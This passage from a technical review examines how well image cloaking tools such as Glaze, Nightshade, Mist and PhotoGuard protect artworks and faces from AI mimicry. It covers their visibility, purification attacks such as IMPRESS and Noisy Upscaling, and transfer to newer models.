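Leaving the smooth areas of a picture uncloaked makes the change harder to see, but a model can still learn the style from the uncloaked parts. Ahn and colleagues tested a form of partial cloaking, applied only to the central or facial area of paintings. The imitations had an FID of 260.2, compared with 299.1 when they cloaked the whole picture (higher means better protection here).

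Impasto changes the whole picture but varies the strength of the change. It computes a map $\mathcal{M}$ with values near 1 where people would easily notice a change and near 0 where they would not. The search includes a penalty based on $|\mathcal{M}_i \delta_i|$, where $\delta_i$ is the change to pixel $i$, so a change in a clear sky is penalized more than the same change in foliage. The map comes from existing models of the smallest difference the eye can detect, which are based on properties such as brightness and local contrast.

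A map based on local contrast reduced the visible difference from 0.212 to 0.169 on DISTS, another learned measure of image distance, but it also reduced the FID of the imitations from 299.1 to 280.8. The picture looked closer to the original but lost some protection. The best map varied from picture to picture, so Impasto combines several maps and adjusts their weights for each picture. This approach should help least with a drawing made almost entirely of flat colour, which has few places to move the cloak to.

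### Matching the strength to the picture

A cloak often shows most on the pictures that are easiest to protect. Kang and colleagues compared artworks cloaked at the same pixel cap and found an average LPIPS of 0.207 in the half that was easier to protect and 0.093 in the harder half. Complex texture hides a cloak but also makes an artwork harder to protect. Using a single strength for a whole portfolio therefore damages some pictures more than necessary and leaves others poorly protected.

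The PATINA tool chooses a cloak for each artwork. It first applies a short trial cloak and measures how the picture and several unmodified networks respond. From these measurements, it predicts the protection that six cloaking methods would give at nine strengths each, then picks the weakest combination whose predicted protection is sufficient. This takes about 28% as much computation as one fine-tuning run.

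The comparison below counts an artwork as protected if it reaches the five raters' threshold, at which about half of the imitations fail. The figures are for one of the team's two measures of style similarity:

| | One method, one pixel cap | One method, one LPIPS cap | PATINA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artworks protected at an average LPIPS of 0.10 | 69.4% | 85.7% | 87.7% |
| Artworks protected at an average LPIPS of 0.15 | 82.2% | 92.4% | 96.2% |
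| Average LPIPS needed to protect 90% | 0.225 | 0.135 | 0.110 |

Most of the improvement comes from capping LPIPS for each picture instead of capping pixel values. An owner can do that without a predictor by trying several strengths and keeping the strongest one that stays within the limit. However, comparing methods at equal LPIPS favours the one that controls LPIPS directly. At an equal average pixel change of 6/255, the LPIPS cap protected fewer artworks than a single cap on pixel values (75.8% against 80.1%).

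These results also show a steeper trade-off than the Glaze survey did. With one pixel cap for all the artworks, raising the average LPIPS from 0.10 to 0.15 protected another 13% of them. Under a stricter threshold, at which about 80% of the imitations fail, even PATINA needed an average LPIPS of 0.275 to protect 90% of the artworks. That is nominally above the budget at which two thirds of the surveyed artists were unwilling to post their work.

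Flat digital art may be an exception to the helpful pattern. Of the three collections in the study, the one with more flat designs and modern digital art was the hardest to protect, and differences in texture did not explain why. Kang and colleagues suspect that the kind of image is part of the reason. An illustrator who works in flat colour could therefore end up with a visible cloak that protects poorly.

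### Whether viewers are "unaffected"

Viewers can still tell what a cloaked picture shows. The formal evidence is that a captioning model described Glaze's pictures correctly. This tested software rather than people, but there is little reason to doubt the claim when the changes are this small. Most artists in the survey found a cloak at 0.05 acceptable, though this does not establish that it went unnoticed.

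The other human ratings do not settle this either. The 185 people in the Nightshade study rated images from poisoned generators, not the poison images themselves, so no comparable survey supports the budget of 0.07. Kang and colleagues had raters judge imitations, and measured visibility with LPIPS. Ahn and colleagues state that earlier protections leave discernible traces, and Devulapally and colleagues describe noise and artefacts in the pictures that pixel-based methods produce. Both groups were promoting less visible alternatives, but their descriptions are consistent with the artists' reluctance at higher budgets.

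The same-or-different test that Zhang and colleagues used for distorted patches would directly measure whether people notice cloaking if someone ran it on whole cloaked artworks. It would need identical pairs as a control, because people also report differences that are not there. In the 2018 experiment, each participant saw 40 control pairs, of which 32 were identical and 8 differed by heavy noise. Participants called 70.4% of the control pairs the same. Even if they never missed the heavy noise, they called about 12% of the identical pairs different.

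## Testing whether a cloak survives image cleaning

A change too faint to bother a viewer may also be easy to remove. Before fine-tuning a model, a mimic can compress the downloaded pictures, blur them or run them through another image model, and each of these may damage the cloak more than it damages the painting. Whether the cloak survives depends on the cleaning method, which the mimic chooses after the artist has published.

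### Why the artist is at a disadvantage

In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) worked out what this order of events means for face-cloaking tools such as Fawkes. In the usual test, a user perturbs her photographs, a company trains a model on them, and the tool passes if the model fails to recognise her in an ordinary picture. The test covers only one round of training, but a real company keeps the photographs and can train on them again.

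Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe a game with many rounds, in each of which the user posts new photographs, perturbed in whatever way she thinks best, and the company can train on everything it has collected so far. Suppose in round 10 the company discovers a training method that defeats every perturbation she used up to round 6. It can train on the photographs from those six rounds and ignore the later ones, so her improvements since then do not protect her. She needs perturbations that withstand all future methods, because the company needs only one method that works on some of her old pictures. The team therefore rejects the comparison with an arms race, in which each side can answer the other's latest move.

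The company also has more information than the user. Fawkes is public, so the company can run it on its own photographs and study the results. The user cannot see the company's model and never finds out whether her protection worked.

The team tested both advantages on more than 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities, using Fawkes and the similar tool LowKey. An ordinary recognition model had an error rate of 8% for unprotected people and 55% to 77% for protected ones. They then ran the tools on photographs of half the celebrities and trained the model to recognise each person in both the original and the perturbed versions. After this training, it recognised protected people as well as unprotected ones. A separate detector, trained on pictures of only 25 people, distinguished perturbed photographs from ordinary ones with 99.8% precision and recall, so it rarely raised a false alarm or missed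 a perturbed picture.

A company that knows nothing about these tools can still defeat them by waiting for better recognition models. Fawkes, released in July 2020, failed against MagFace, a recognition model from March 2021. An updated Fawkes, released in April 2021, also failed against MagFace. The update caused a 100% error rate on Celeb1M, the model its developers had used as a surrogate, but the rate was only 6% when half of a user's pictures carried the old perturbation and half the new one. The update therefore did not protect people who had already posted pictures with the old perturbation.

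Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest making each user's perturbation depend on a secret random choice, so that studying the public tool would help the company less. Nobody had designed such a tool at the time, and it would still be vulnerable to a company that waits.

The argument also applies to paintings, but less strongly, because painters change their styles. A face recognition model trained on photographs of somebody aged 20 still works when she is 30. In the Glaze survey, more than 81% of the artists said their style had changed during their career, and half of those were less concerned about theft of their old style. A mimic who removes the cloaks from ten-year-old pictures may obtain a style that the painter has since given up.

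Shan and colleagues replied in the Glaze paper that traces of a cloak too weak to make face recognition return the wrong name can still spoil an imitation of an artist's style. A mimic therefore has to clean images more thoroughly than a face recognition company does, without ruining the brushwork. But the mimic can try new cleaning methods after the art is published, and Shan and colleagues concede that a future countermeasure may expose art that Glaze protects today.

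### The Glaze team's own tests

For their countermeasure tests, Shan and colleagues assumed a mimic who knows Glaze's algorithm and has its encoder. They used the same 13 artists as in their main survey and relied on ratings by artists.

They started with random noise and compression. Both weakened the cloak, but the imitations got worse at least as fast, because a model trained on noisy pictures learns to generate noisy pictures. Artist-rated protection stayed above 87.4%. They then tried to repair the damage with software that removes noise or sharpens an enlarged image. The repaired imitations looked better but still had flaws in complicated areas such as faces, and protection stayed above 85.3%.

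The team also adapted the training method that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had used against face cloaks. They trained the generator's encoder on Glaze's cloaked pictures so that it would respond less to the cloaks. As training went on, the target style faded from the imitations, but the generator's images got worse. Artist-rated protection fell and then rose again, never dropping below 88.7%. The same approach had completely removed the protection of faces, so the difference between recognising faces and generating art had a measurable effect.

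Trying to detect cloaked pictures did not help the mimic much either. The researchers gave a detector 20 originals by each of four artists and used it to flag pictures that did not fit. It found fewer than 53% of the cloaked pictures, and more than a third of those it flagged were uncloaked. After Glaze's release, outsiders tried to smooth the cloak away with repeated filtering. Shan and colleagues trained a model on smoothed pictures and judged from example images that the protection held.

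These tests show that some obvious cleaning methods fail. However, a rating above 85% could mean either that the cloak survived or that the cleaning spoiled the pictures too badly for any model to learn from them. The ratings do not distinguish between the two because artists counted an ugly imitation as successful protection. A mimic whose cleaning method spoils the pictures will try another one. The tests also applied the repair tools to the finished imitations, after the model had learned from damaged pictures, but a mimic could repair the pictures before training.

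### IMPRESS and the reply from Chicago

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *IMPRESS*, based their cleaning method on a trace that cloaks leave. If a program encodes an ordinary painting and decodes it again, the result looks almost the same. When they did this with a Monet that they had cloaked towards cubism, the result looked visibly more cubist. With $\Phi$ for the encoder and $D$ for the decoder, the size of the trace in a cloaked picture $x' = x + \delta$ is

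$$\|x' - D(\Phi(x'))\|$$

IMPRESS searches for a picture that looks like the cloaked one but changes little when encoded and decoded.

The trace is hard to avoid for a cloak that targets the encoder. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|x - D(\Phi(x'))\| \;\le\; \|\delta\| + \|x' - D(\Phi(x'))\|$$

The left side measures how much the decoded latent differs from the original painting. If the cloak is faint, the first term on the right is small. If the trace is small too, the decoded latent must look nearly like the original. A faint cloak that strongly shifts the decoded picture must therefore leave a trace. The inequality measures differences in pixels rather than style, and it does not cover changes to the latent that disrupt the denoiser but have little effect on the decoder's output.

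Cao and colleagues cloaked paintings from WikiArt, cleaned them and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 24 pictures per artist. They scored the imitations with two automatic classifiers, one based on CLIP and one on a diffusion model. The table shows the share of imitations for which the artist's genre was among a classifier's top three choices, so a higher figure means better mimicry:

| Pictures used for fine-tuning | CLIP classifier | Diffusion classifier |
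|---|---|---|
| Uncloaked | 90.8% | 95.4% |
| Cloaked | 42.5% | 42.9% |
| Cloaked and cleaned | 87.0% | 82.3% |
| Cloaked with an adapted cloak | 40.8% | 44.1% |
| Adapted cloak, cleaned | 81.9% | 84.0% |

Simpler methods were less effective. As measured by the diffusion classifier, compression and resizing each raised the share to about 68%, while random noise left it at 41%.

The team made the "adapted" cloak by adding a penalty on the trace to Glaze's objective. This improved the artist's protection by about five percentage points on one classifier and not at all on the other. With the heaviest penalty, the cloak was useless even before cleaning, and CLIP recognised the genre in 77.1% of the imitations, as the inequality would suggest. But this was a simple attempt by people who wanted to show that cleaning works, and a specialist in cloaking might do better.

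CLIP still found the artist's genre in a surprisingly high 42.5% of imitations made from cloaked pictures that had not been cleaned, compared with about 4% in the main Glaze experiments, which used a similar top-three test. Cao and colleagues had reproduced Glaze from a description in an early version of its paper. Their copy, or their way of fine-tuning, gave the artist far less protection, so we cannot infer from the 87.0% figure how well the released program would have withstood IMPRESS.

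They also tested PhotoGuard on 80 portraits. They edited each original and its protected copy, then compared the two edits with a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images. The score was 0.41 without cleaning, 0.49 with either IMPRESS or plain resizing, and 0.52 with compression. Resizing and compression, which anybody can do with an ordinary image editor, therefore weakened PhotoGuard's protection at least as much as IMPRESS did, although the edits remained far from identical.

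Within two months, the Glaze team responded by running the IMPRESS code and found three problems, described in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023). IMPRESS worked poorly for the living artists Karla Ortiz and Kim van Deun, whose work the base model had learned less well than Monet's. It left heavy artefacts in imitations of smooth styles, even for historical painters such as Ivan Aivazovsky and Ivan Shishkin. It also blurred uncloaked paintings by removing their texture. The evidence was example images from four artists, without ratings.

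Their strongest point is that CLIP will label even a very bad cubist picture "cubism", so a cleaning method that keeps the genre but ruins the image still scores well. With Glaze 1.1, in October 2023, the team had stopped using CLIP to measure success. They regarded ratings by people as the standard, but noted that professional artists are expensive to recruit and that typical online raters may not know enough about art.

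Shan and colleagues also suggested that a cloak may have legal value even if it can be removed. Section 1201 of US copyright law prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to a work. They think cloaking a picture probably counts as an explicit refusal to allow training on it, but they call it an open question whether removing the cloak would violate Section 1201.

### Three tools, four cleaning methods and paired comparisons

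Hönig and colleagues took up both complaints by including living artists and using human raters. Besides Glaze 1.1.1, they tested Anti-DreamBooth, which targets the denoiser, and the version of Mist that targets only the encoder, with the same ten artists and the same fine-tuning script for all three. They cleaned the cloaked pictures in four ways:

- *Gaussian noising* adds random noise.
- *DiffPure* passes each picture through a diffusion model that rebuilds it slightly.
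- *Noisy Upscaling* rebuilds it with a model intended for enlarging images.
- *IMPRESS++* extends IMPRESS and also changes how the fine-tuned model generates its images.

Only IMPRESS++ needs access to the internals of the model that the mimic fine-tunes, so the other methods would also work with a company's online fine-tuning service.

For every combination of artist, tool and cleaning method, the team generated images for ten prompts, such as "a castle in the jungle". Five raters compared each image with an imitation made from uncloaked art, as in the test of uncleaned Glaze. The success rate is the share of votes for the image made from cloaked art, and 50% means that the cloak no longer provides measurable protection. The table gives the average rate for quality, then for style:

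| Cleaning | Glaze | Mist | Anti-DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% / 30.8% | 9.0% / 19.4% | 11.6% / 21.8% |
| Gaussian noising | 29.6% / 35.4% | 21.0% / 35.4% | 20.6% / 31.2% |
| IMPRESS++ | 35.4% / 27.8% | 37.4% / 31.6% | 32.2% / 28.6% |
| DiffPure | 32.0% / 37.6% | 35.8% / 37.4% | 26.6% / 31.0% |
| Noisy Upscaling | 39.4% / 41.6% | 42.8% / 44.2% | 45.0% / 44.0% |
| Best of the four | 56.6% / 51.2% | 62.0% / 53.4% | 56.6% / 52.4% |

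Hönig and colleagues summarise the success rate of mimicry against Glaze without cleaning as 30%, which they achieved just by using a different training script from the Glaze team's. With Noisy Upscaling, the success rate for the median artist, averaged over quality and style, was above 40% against each tool. Glaze gave the weakest protection of the three before cleaning, but the strongest by a small margin after Noisy Upscaling. A tool's performance on uncleaned images is evidently a poor guide to its performance after cleaning.

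Noisy Upscaling closely resembles a method that the Glaze team had found ineffective. That method compressed the picture first, and Hönig and colleagues found that the upscaling model exaggerated the flaws that compression leaves. Preparing the picture differently was enough to make Noisy Upscaling the best of the four methods. It took 217 seconds per picture on a workstation graphics card, or just over an hour for an artist's 18 pictures.

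The team also tested whether Noisy Upscaling degrades a painting. They applied it to uncloaked originals by six of the artists and asked raters to compare the results with the untouched versions. The raters preferred the processed version in 50% of comparisons for quality and 48.3% for style. The test used only two paintings per artist, but it suggests that this method avoids the damage Shan and colleagues saw with IMPRESS.

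Noisy Upscaling worked about as well whether or not the model already knew the artist. Across the three tools, its success rate averaged 42.2% for historical artists and 43.5% for contemporary ones. Results for individual artists varied much more. With Glaze, the success rate for quality ranged from 12% for one contemporary artist, whom the model imitated poorly even from uncloaked pictures, to 56% for Alphonse Mucha and Edward Hopper. Each artist's figure is based on only 50 votes, so a true rate of 50% could easily produce a result anywhere from 36% to 64%.

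The figures for the best of the four methods need more caution because, for each prompt, the team counted only the method that raters liked best. This was meant to represent a mimic who tries all four and keeps the best image, but the model trained on uncloaked art had only one attempt. Choosing the winner after the vote also counts lucky votes as successes. A rate of 62% therefore doesn't mean that cloaking and cleaning improved the imitations, although a determined mimic would try several methods and pick one.

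Hönig and colleagues limited Mist and Anti-DreamBooth to a budget of 8/255, less than half the 17/255 that Liang and Wu used for Mist in their comparison of objectives. If a cloak were stronger and more visible, more of it might remain after cleaning.

### Whether lay raters can judge

The raters were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and answers in a first trial were barely better than chance. Hönig and colleagues then added a training session and control pairs with an obvious answer, such as an image beside a noisy copy of itself. They accepted work only from people who got at least 80% of the controls right.

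Careless answers are a particular problem in this design because they push the rate towards 50%, which counts as success for the mimic. The table allows a rough check of how large the effect could be. Suppose that a share $r$ of the votes are coin tosses and that careful raters prefer the cleaned image at a rate $s$. The observed rate is then

$$0.5\,r + (1-r)\,s$$

Each rater judged all the tools and cleaning methods for one artist, and images from uncleaned Mist received only 9.0% of the votes for quality. Even if careful raters never preferred those images, the guessing rate $r$ could be at most 0.18. At that rate, the 39.4% for Glaze after Noisy Upscaling would correspond to 37% among careful raters, and the 42.8% for Mist to 41%. Guessing at a constant rate can therefore explain only a small part of the improvement.

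Careful lay raters may still overlook differences that a painter would notice, such as the handling of edges or an unusual use of colour, which would make cleaning appear more successful than it is. Hönig and colleagues answer that most people who buy art are not artists, and that an imitation good enough for buyers can take work from an artist. This is a good answer to the worry about lost commissions. It is weaker for an artist who objects to a machine reproducing her style at all, because her own judgement and that of her colleagues matter more in that case. A few artists told the team that the cleaned imitations captured their styles, but there were too few of them for a statistical result.

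A paired comparison also measures something narrower than the Glaze survey. A success rate of 40% means that raters preferred the imitation made from uncloaked art in six out of ten votes, but it doesn't show whether either image was good enough to sell. In a separate check, raters called at least 70% of the imitations made from uncloaked art successful, so the image used as the standard was usually, but not always, usable.

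### New versions and new ways to clean

Glaze 2.0 appeared after Hönig and colleagues had finished their user study. Its developers promised better protection against newer models, especially for smooth art such as cartoons. Hönig and colleagues tried it on pictures by a contemporary artist who draws in that style. The cloak was more visible than before, but they judged that imitations made after Noisy Upscaling were still almost perfect. They reached the same conclusion about version 2 of Mist. These were spot checks on one artist, without raters.

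Hönig and colleagues informed the developers of all three tools before publishing. Shan and colleagues responded with Glaze 2.1, which they describe on the project's website as including changes to resist a new attack. Hönig and colleagues accept that it protects against the specific methods they had tested. The current version is therefore the better choice for new work, but updating does not protect copies that others downloaded earlier.

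A developer can try to anticipate cleaning by building it into the search for the cloak. If $g$ stands for a cleaning method drawn at random from a collection, the program can minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{g}\,\big\|\Phi(g(x+\delta)) - z_{\text{target}}\big\|_2^2$$

so that the latent stays near the target even after cleaning. This only covers methods that the developer has thought of or that resemble them, and a perturbation that must work under many conditions has less of its budget for each. The minor change that produced Noisy Upscaling shows how far a small variation can take a mimic outside such a collection.

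The next major challenge came from *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025), a USENIX Security conference paper describing a program that learns to remove a particular tool's perturbations. According to the University of Cambridge, where Foerster is a doctoral student, the program learns their characteristics from publicly available examples, recognises altered pictures and then removes the alteration. It identified Nightshade's images with 99.98% accuracy.

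By contrast, the detector in the Glaze paper found fewer than 53% of cloaked pictures. Apart from the difference in tools, the main reason is probably the training data. The Glaze team's detector was trained only on originals and had to flag anything unusual, whereas LightShed learned from examples of the perturbation. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' detector for cloaked faces also had such examples and reached 99.8%. Anyone who can run a public cloaking tool can produce as many examples as they need.

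Detection is easier than restoration, though, and the 99.98% figure does not measure how good an imitation would be after removal. TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) goes further and describes both Glaze and Nightshade as offering only a false sense of protection. The project releases its code on request and for research only, which limits casual misuse. In a University of Cambridge article, Foerster presented the work as a reason to develop more resilient tools and to tell artists that they are still at risk.

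Some mimics may not need a specialised program. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...* (2026) reports that general image-to-image models can defeat such protections, and it predicts that the threat will grow as these models improve. The project page *Are Existing Image Protections Already Obsolete?* lists invisible watermarks, style cloaks and deepfake shields among the protections that the models erase. These serve different purposes, so a method that removes all of them probably exploits what they share, a faint pattern that the picture doesn't need. Companies improve image models for other reasons, so a mimic only has to apply the latest one to files saved years ago, which is the waiting strategy that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues described in 2021.

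### What a credible adaptive test must include

In an adaptive test, the opponent knows the protection and chooses a method to defeat it. The tester must therefore let the opponent run the protection tool on other pictures and learn from the results, as LightShed does. The opponent should also be able to change the fine-tuning script and the captions, because cleaning the images is only one way to attack the protection. In the study by Liu and colleagues, captions that named the noise helped a model separate it from the person in the photographs.

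A tester who wants the cloak to fail should adjust each cleaning method to work as well as it can against that particular cloak, because running a fixed list of methods is not enough. Mist's developers claimed resistance to DiffPure after testing it with an old, low-resolution model, and Hönig and colleagues cleaned images much more effectively with a newer one. Hönig and colleagues also point out that in research on classifiers, many defences passed their developers' adaptive tests but were later broken by other people's stronger attacks. A developer's own test is useful for finding weaknesses early, but outsiders should repeat it on the released program. The result for IMPRESS shows the risk of testing a reconstruction instead.

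Interpreting the result requires four sets of imitations, made from uncloaked pictures, cloaked pictures, and cleaned copies of each. If imitations from cleaned uncloaked pictures are bad, the cleaning method is at fault, and bad imitations from cleaned cloaked pictures are not evidence that the cloak survived. The test of *Latent Diffusion Unlearning* by Devulapally and colleagues lacked this control. The fine-tuning script must also imitate the artist well from uncloaked pictures, since a poor script makes any cloak look effective.

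People should judge quality and style separately. A panel of artists and a panel of potential buyers would show whether the two groups disagree, which neither the Glaze survey nor the study by Hönig and colleagues could do. The test should include work by living artists whose styles the base model has not learned, and by painters of both smooth and textured pictures.

An average over artists is of limited use to any one artist, because a mimic usually wants one particular style. A test report should therefore give each artist's result and the success rate of the best cleaning method against that artist. This takes more votes than the existing studies collected. Reliably distinguishing a true rate of 40% from 50% for one artist takes about 200 independent votes, four times as many as Hönig and colleagues had for each artist and method. Testers should choose the best method on one set of images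 and measure its success on another, so that lucky votes do not inflate the result.

Finally, researchers need to repeat the test on old files, because a cloak that passes in the year of its release has passed only against that year's methods. They could measure how long the protection lasts by keeping a fixed collection of pictures cloaked with each version and trying every new image model on it. An artist deciding whether to post a picture needs that figure at least as much as the success rate on the day of release.

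## Testing on other models, mixed portfolios and copying without training

In most of the tests so far, the owner computed her cloak on the same encoder that the mimic used. In practice she publishes first and the mimic picks a model later, possibly one that doesn't exist yet, so her protection depends on whether the cloak transfers to that model.

A rough calculation shows what transfer requires. For small changes, an encoder shifts a picture's latent by about $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ lists how strongly each number in the latent responds to each pixel value. If the owner wants the shift $r$ on her surrogate, each step of the search changes the pixels in the direction $J_s^{\top}r$. The mimic's encoder turns that step into the shift

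$$J_m J_s^{\top} r$$

This shift always has a component in the direction she wanted if the two encoders are the same, but if they respond to different pixel patterns, most of it cancels out or points in an arbitrary direction.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 share an encoder, so testing a cloak made on one version against the other is an easy test. *ID-Cloak* (2025) tested face cloaks this way in both directions and reports only a slight loss of effectiveness. This suggests that changing the denoiser within the Stable Diffusion family weakens a cloak only a little, but not that the cloak would still work on a model with a different encoder.

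The owner also can't foresee which model the mimic will use to clean the pictures. *StyleGuard* (2025) computes cloaks on Stable Diffusion 1.4 together with a fourfold upscaler. In the test, the mimic cleaned cloaked van Gogh paintings with a related twofold upscaler and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on them. The imitations still lost quality and changed style. Kang and colleagues later tried three cloaking methods, including StyleGuard, against Noisy Upscaling at a strength of 18/255. The best single method protected only about half of the artworks.

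### Glaze on other encoders and a commercial service

Shan and colleagues tested Glaze with encoders that differed more. The mimic used Stable Diffusion with its usual type of encoder, while the artist computed her cloaks on a VQ-VAE, which has a different architecture. They tested one VQ-VAE trained on ImageNet photographs, like the mimic's encoder, and another trained on celebrity faces from CelebA. Artist-rated protection stayed above 90.2% and the genre shift above 94.0%, at most a few percentage points below the results with a shared encoder. Protection was slightly better when the two encoders had the same training data.

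The team then uploaded work by four working artists and 19 historical ones to scenario.gg, a commercial service that trained a model on a customer's pictures. Without cloaks, artists rated the protection successful in 6.2% of cases for the working artists and 7.2% for the historical ones. With cloaks, the rates were 92.5% and 92.1%.

The researchers did not know which model or training method the service used, so they could not have adjusted Glaze to it. The test is some evidence that Glaze did not depend on the team's own fine-tuning script, although later work found the results sensitive to that script. It is weaker evidence that Glaze transfers to a new encoder, because the service may have used Stable Diffusion's encoder. Shan and colleagues' Nightshade paper lists the service, scenario.gg, among the companies that continue training public models. The service also imitated artists somewhat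 less well than the team's own models did, probably because it trained for fewer steps.

### Nightshade with four surrogates

The Nightshade team tested every pairing of four surrogates with four trained models, using 200 poison images per concept. The table shows how often CLIP did not recognise the poisoned concept in the generated images. This rate was below 8% for unpoisoned models.

| Surrogate | Trained: from-scratch model | Trained: Stable Diffusion 2 | Trained: SDXL | Trained: DeepFloyd |
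|---|---|---|---|---|
| From-scratch model | 96% | 76% | 72% | 79% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 87% | 87% | 78% | 86% |
| SDXL | 90% | 85% | 91% | 90% |
| DeepFloyd | 87% | 81% | 80% | 90% |

The highest success rate, 96%, came from poison computed on the same model that the trainer used. When the models differed, success rates ranged from 72% to 90%. Poison from the small model trained from scratch succeeded in an average of 76% of cases on the three other models, compared with 88% for poison from SDXL. Against DeepFloyd, poison from SDXL worked as well as poison from DeepFloyd itself.

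Shan and colleagues suggest that poison computed with SDXL transfers best because SDXL is a stronger model whose features other models are more likely to share. An encoder trained on a small collection may respond to peculiarities of that collection, and a perturbation that exploits them has no effect on other models. But Nightshade also uses a generator to make the anchor images, the cat pictures that it shifts the dog pictures towards. If the team switched that generator along with the surrogate, some of SDXL's advantage may come from clearer and more typical cat pictures. Computing all the poison with one fixed set of anchors would separate the two explanations.

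SDXL was also the hardest model to poison with samples made using a different surrogate model. Those samples succeeded 72% to 80% of the time, compared with 91% for samples made using SDXL itself.

### Cloaks on SDXL

Cloaks for small fine-tuning sets have done much worse on SDXL. Park and colleagues computed face cloaks on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and fine-tuned three base models on the same protected photographs of ten people. The identity score is the one from their main comparison, with lower values meaning better protection:

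| Fine-tuned model | No protection | PhotoGuard | AdvDM | Anti-DreamBooth | PDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (surrogate) | 0.406 | 0.172 | 0.343 | 0.308 | 0.070 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.454 | 0.191 | 0.367 | 0.338 | 0.076 |
| SDXL | 0.662 | 0.687 | 0.696 | 0.693 | 0.461 |

PhotoGuard lowered the score by 58% on both versions of Stable Diffusion, as expected given that they share an encoder. On SDXL, which has a different encoder, PhotoGuard, AdvDM, Anti-DreamBooth and two other methods had no protective effect. PDM still lowered the score on SDXL by 30%, compared with 83% on the older models.

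The encoder may not be the only cause of the failure, because the training script also doubled the width and height of the protected photographs to reach the 1,024 by 1,024 pixels that SDXL trains on. Enlargement spreads every fine pattern in a cloak over more pixels. In another test by Park and colleagues, shrinking the photographs to half size and enlarging them again removed nearly all of PhotoGuard's effect, but shrinking also discards detail, which enlargement alone does not do. Cloaking the photographs at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels would show how much of the loss comes from the encoder.

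*Location Matters* (2026) reports a less complete failure for another face protection, computed on Stable Diffusion 2.1. On SDXL, a detector found no face in 69% of the generated images, and in the rest the average similarity to the protected person was 0.56, compared with 0.07 on the surrogate. The paper concludes that no model faithfully reproduced the person's identity. However, a mimic who generates a few images and keeps the best may well get a usable likeness. Fine-tuning with LoRA also weakened the protection, raising the similarity to 0.26, but with textual inversion it was only 0.03.

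Some artworks seem to keep some protection on SDXL. Kang and colleagues cloaked 100 artworks using Stable Diffusion 2.1, with three methods at a strength of 16/255, then fine-tuned version 1.5 and SDXL on them. The standard deviation of the protection score across artworks was between 0.17 and 0.28, at least 1.6 times the variation between random seeds. If the cloaks had failed on every artwork, the scores would have varied little because all of them would have been close to zero. An artist still can't tell from these results whether her own picture is protected.

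Nightshade was tested differently in most respects, so its 78% success rate on SDXL, with Stable Diffusion 2 as the surrogate, doesn't necessarily contradict these results. Its 200 images all push one word towards one wrong concept, while Park and colleagues fine-tuned on four photographs per person. A Nightshade attack also counts as successful if CLIP merely fails to recognise the concept. Poisoning success rates are therefore a poor guide to how well a style cloak will transfer to other models.

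### Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX and other transformers

Many newer generators, including Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, replace the older kind of denoiser, a convolutional network called a U-Net, with a transformer. A transformer divides the latent into patches, called tokens, and processes them together with the tokens of the prompt. Many of these models also learn a different quantity. In a method called flow matching, the program mixes the latent and the noise as $z_t = (1-t)z + t\epsilon$ and trains the denoiser to minimise

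$$\| v_\theta(z_t, t, c) - (\epsilon - z) \|_2^2$$

The denoiser $v_\theta$ predicts the difference between the noise and the clean latent instead of the noise alone. There is no obvious reason to expect a cloak that pushes a U-Net's noise prediction in a chosen direction to push this prediction the same way. An encoder cloak avoids that problem, but it works only if the new model's encoder responds to the same pixel patterns as the surrogate encoder.

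There is little evidence on fine-tuning these models. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) describes a preliminary test in which perturbations computed on Stable Diffusion 1.5 visibly damaged faces and artistic structure on Stable Diffusion 3. The paper presents this result through example images and calls it not yet conclusive. Kang and colleagues count only a handful of studies on protecting pictures from the newer generators, and they leave open whether their own findings apply to the transformer models FLUX and Qwen-Image.

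None of these studies measures how much protection Glaze, Mist or PDM keeps when a mimic fine-tunes a current model such as Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX. The results on SDXL, which still has a U-Net, give little reason to expect cloaks computed on older models to work well on these newer ones.

### Portfolios that are only partly cloaked

Even if a cloak transfers perfectly, the mimic may have uncloaked pictures. Shan and colleagues tested this by cloaking only a quarter of the pictures in the fine-tuning set, and artists still rated the protection successful in 87.2% of cases. The imitations got closer to the artist's real style as the share of uncloaked pictures grew.

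Some artists could realistically cloak a quarter of their online portfolio. Among artists who already had work online, over 40% expected their number of posted pictures to grow by more than a quarter in the next year. An artist who has 100 pictures online and adds 25 cloaked ones will have a portfolio that is one-fifth cloaked. She can also replace old files on her own site with cloaked versions, but she can't replace copies that other people have downloaded.

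However, the test assumed that the mimic trains on everything, so the 87.2% applies to someone who downloads a portfolio without checking it. A fine-tuning set in the Glaze experiments had about 24 pictures, so if six were cloaked, 18 were clean. In the study by Hönig and colleagues, 18 uncloaked pictures per artist were enough for mostly successful imitations. A mimic can therefore still produce good imitations after discarding the cloaked pictures, either by using a detector or by choosing files from before March 2023, when Glaze first became available. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that a mimic can copy an established artist from older work alone.

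Cloaking a whole portfolio doesn't guarantee protection. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned models on 20 portfolios of four or five artworks each, all cloaked by the same method at the same strength. At an average LPIPS of 0.15, about 25% of the portfolios missed the raters' threshold on one measure of style similarity and 16% missed it on the other. Protection varied about as much between portfolios as between single artworks, so training on several cloaked pictures together did not make protection more consistent.

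A famous artist's portfolio is in effect only partly cloaked, because the base model has already trained on uncloaked copies of the work. The denoiser already produces thick, swirling brushstrokes when the prompt includes "van Gogh", and fine-tuning on cloaked pictures has to overwrite that response. With an unknown painter, fine-tuning only has to attach the wrong style to a name that previously had little effect on the model's output.

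The main Glaze experiments found only a small difference in protection between historical and working artists, about one percentage point. But the mimic in these tests always fine-tuned on the cloaked pictures, which could spoil the images even when the model already knew the style. A mimic who gets a bad imitation of van Gogh can go back to the original base model and type his name, so the practical disadvantage for a famous artist is much larger than the measured difference.

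### Copying from a reference image

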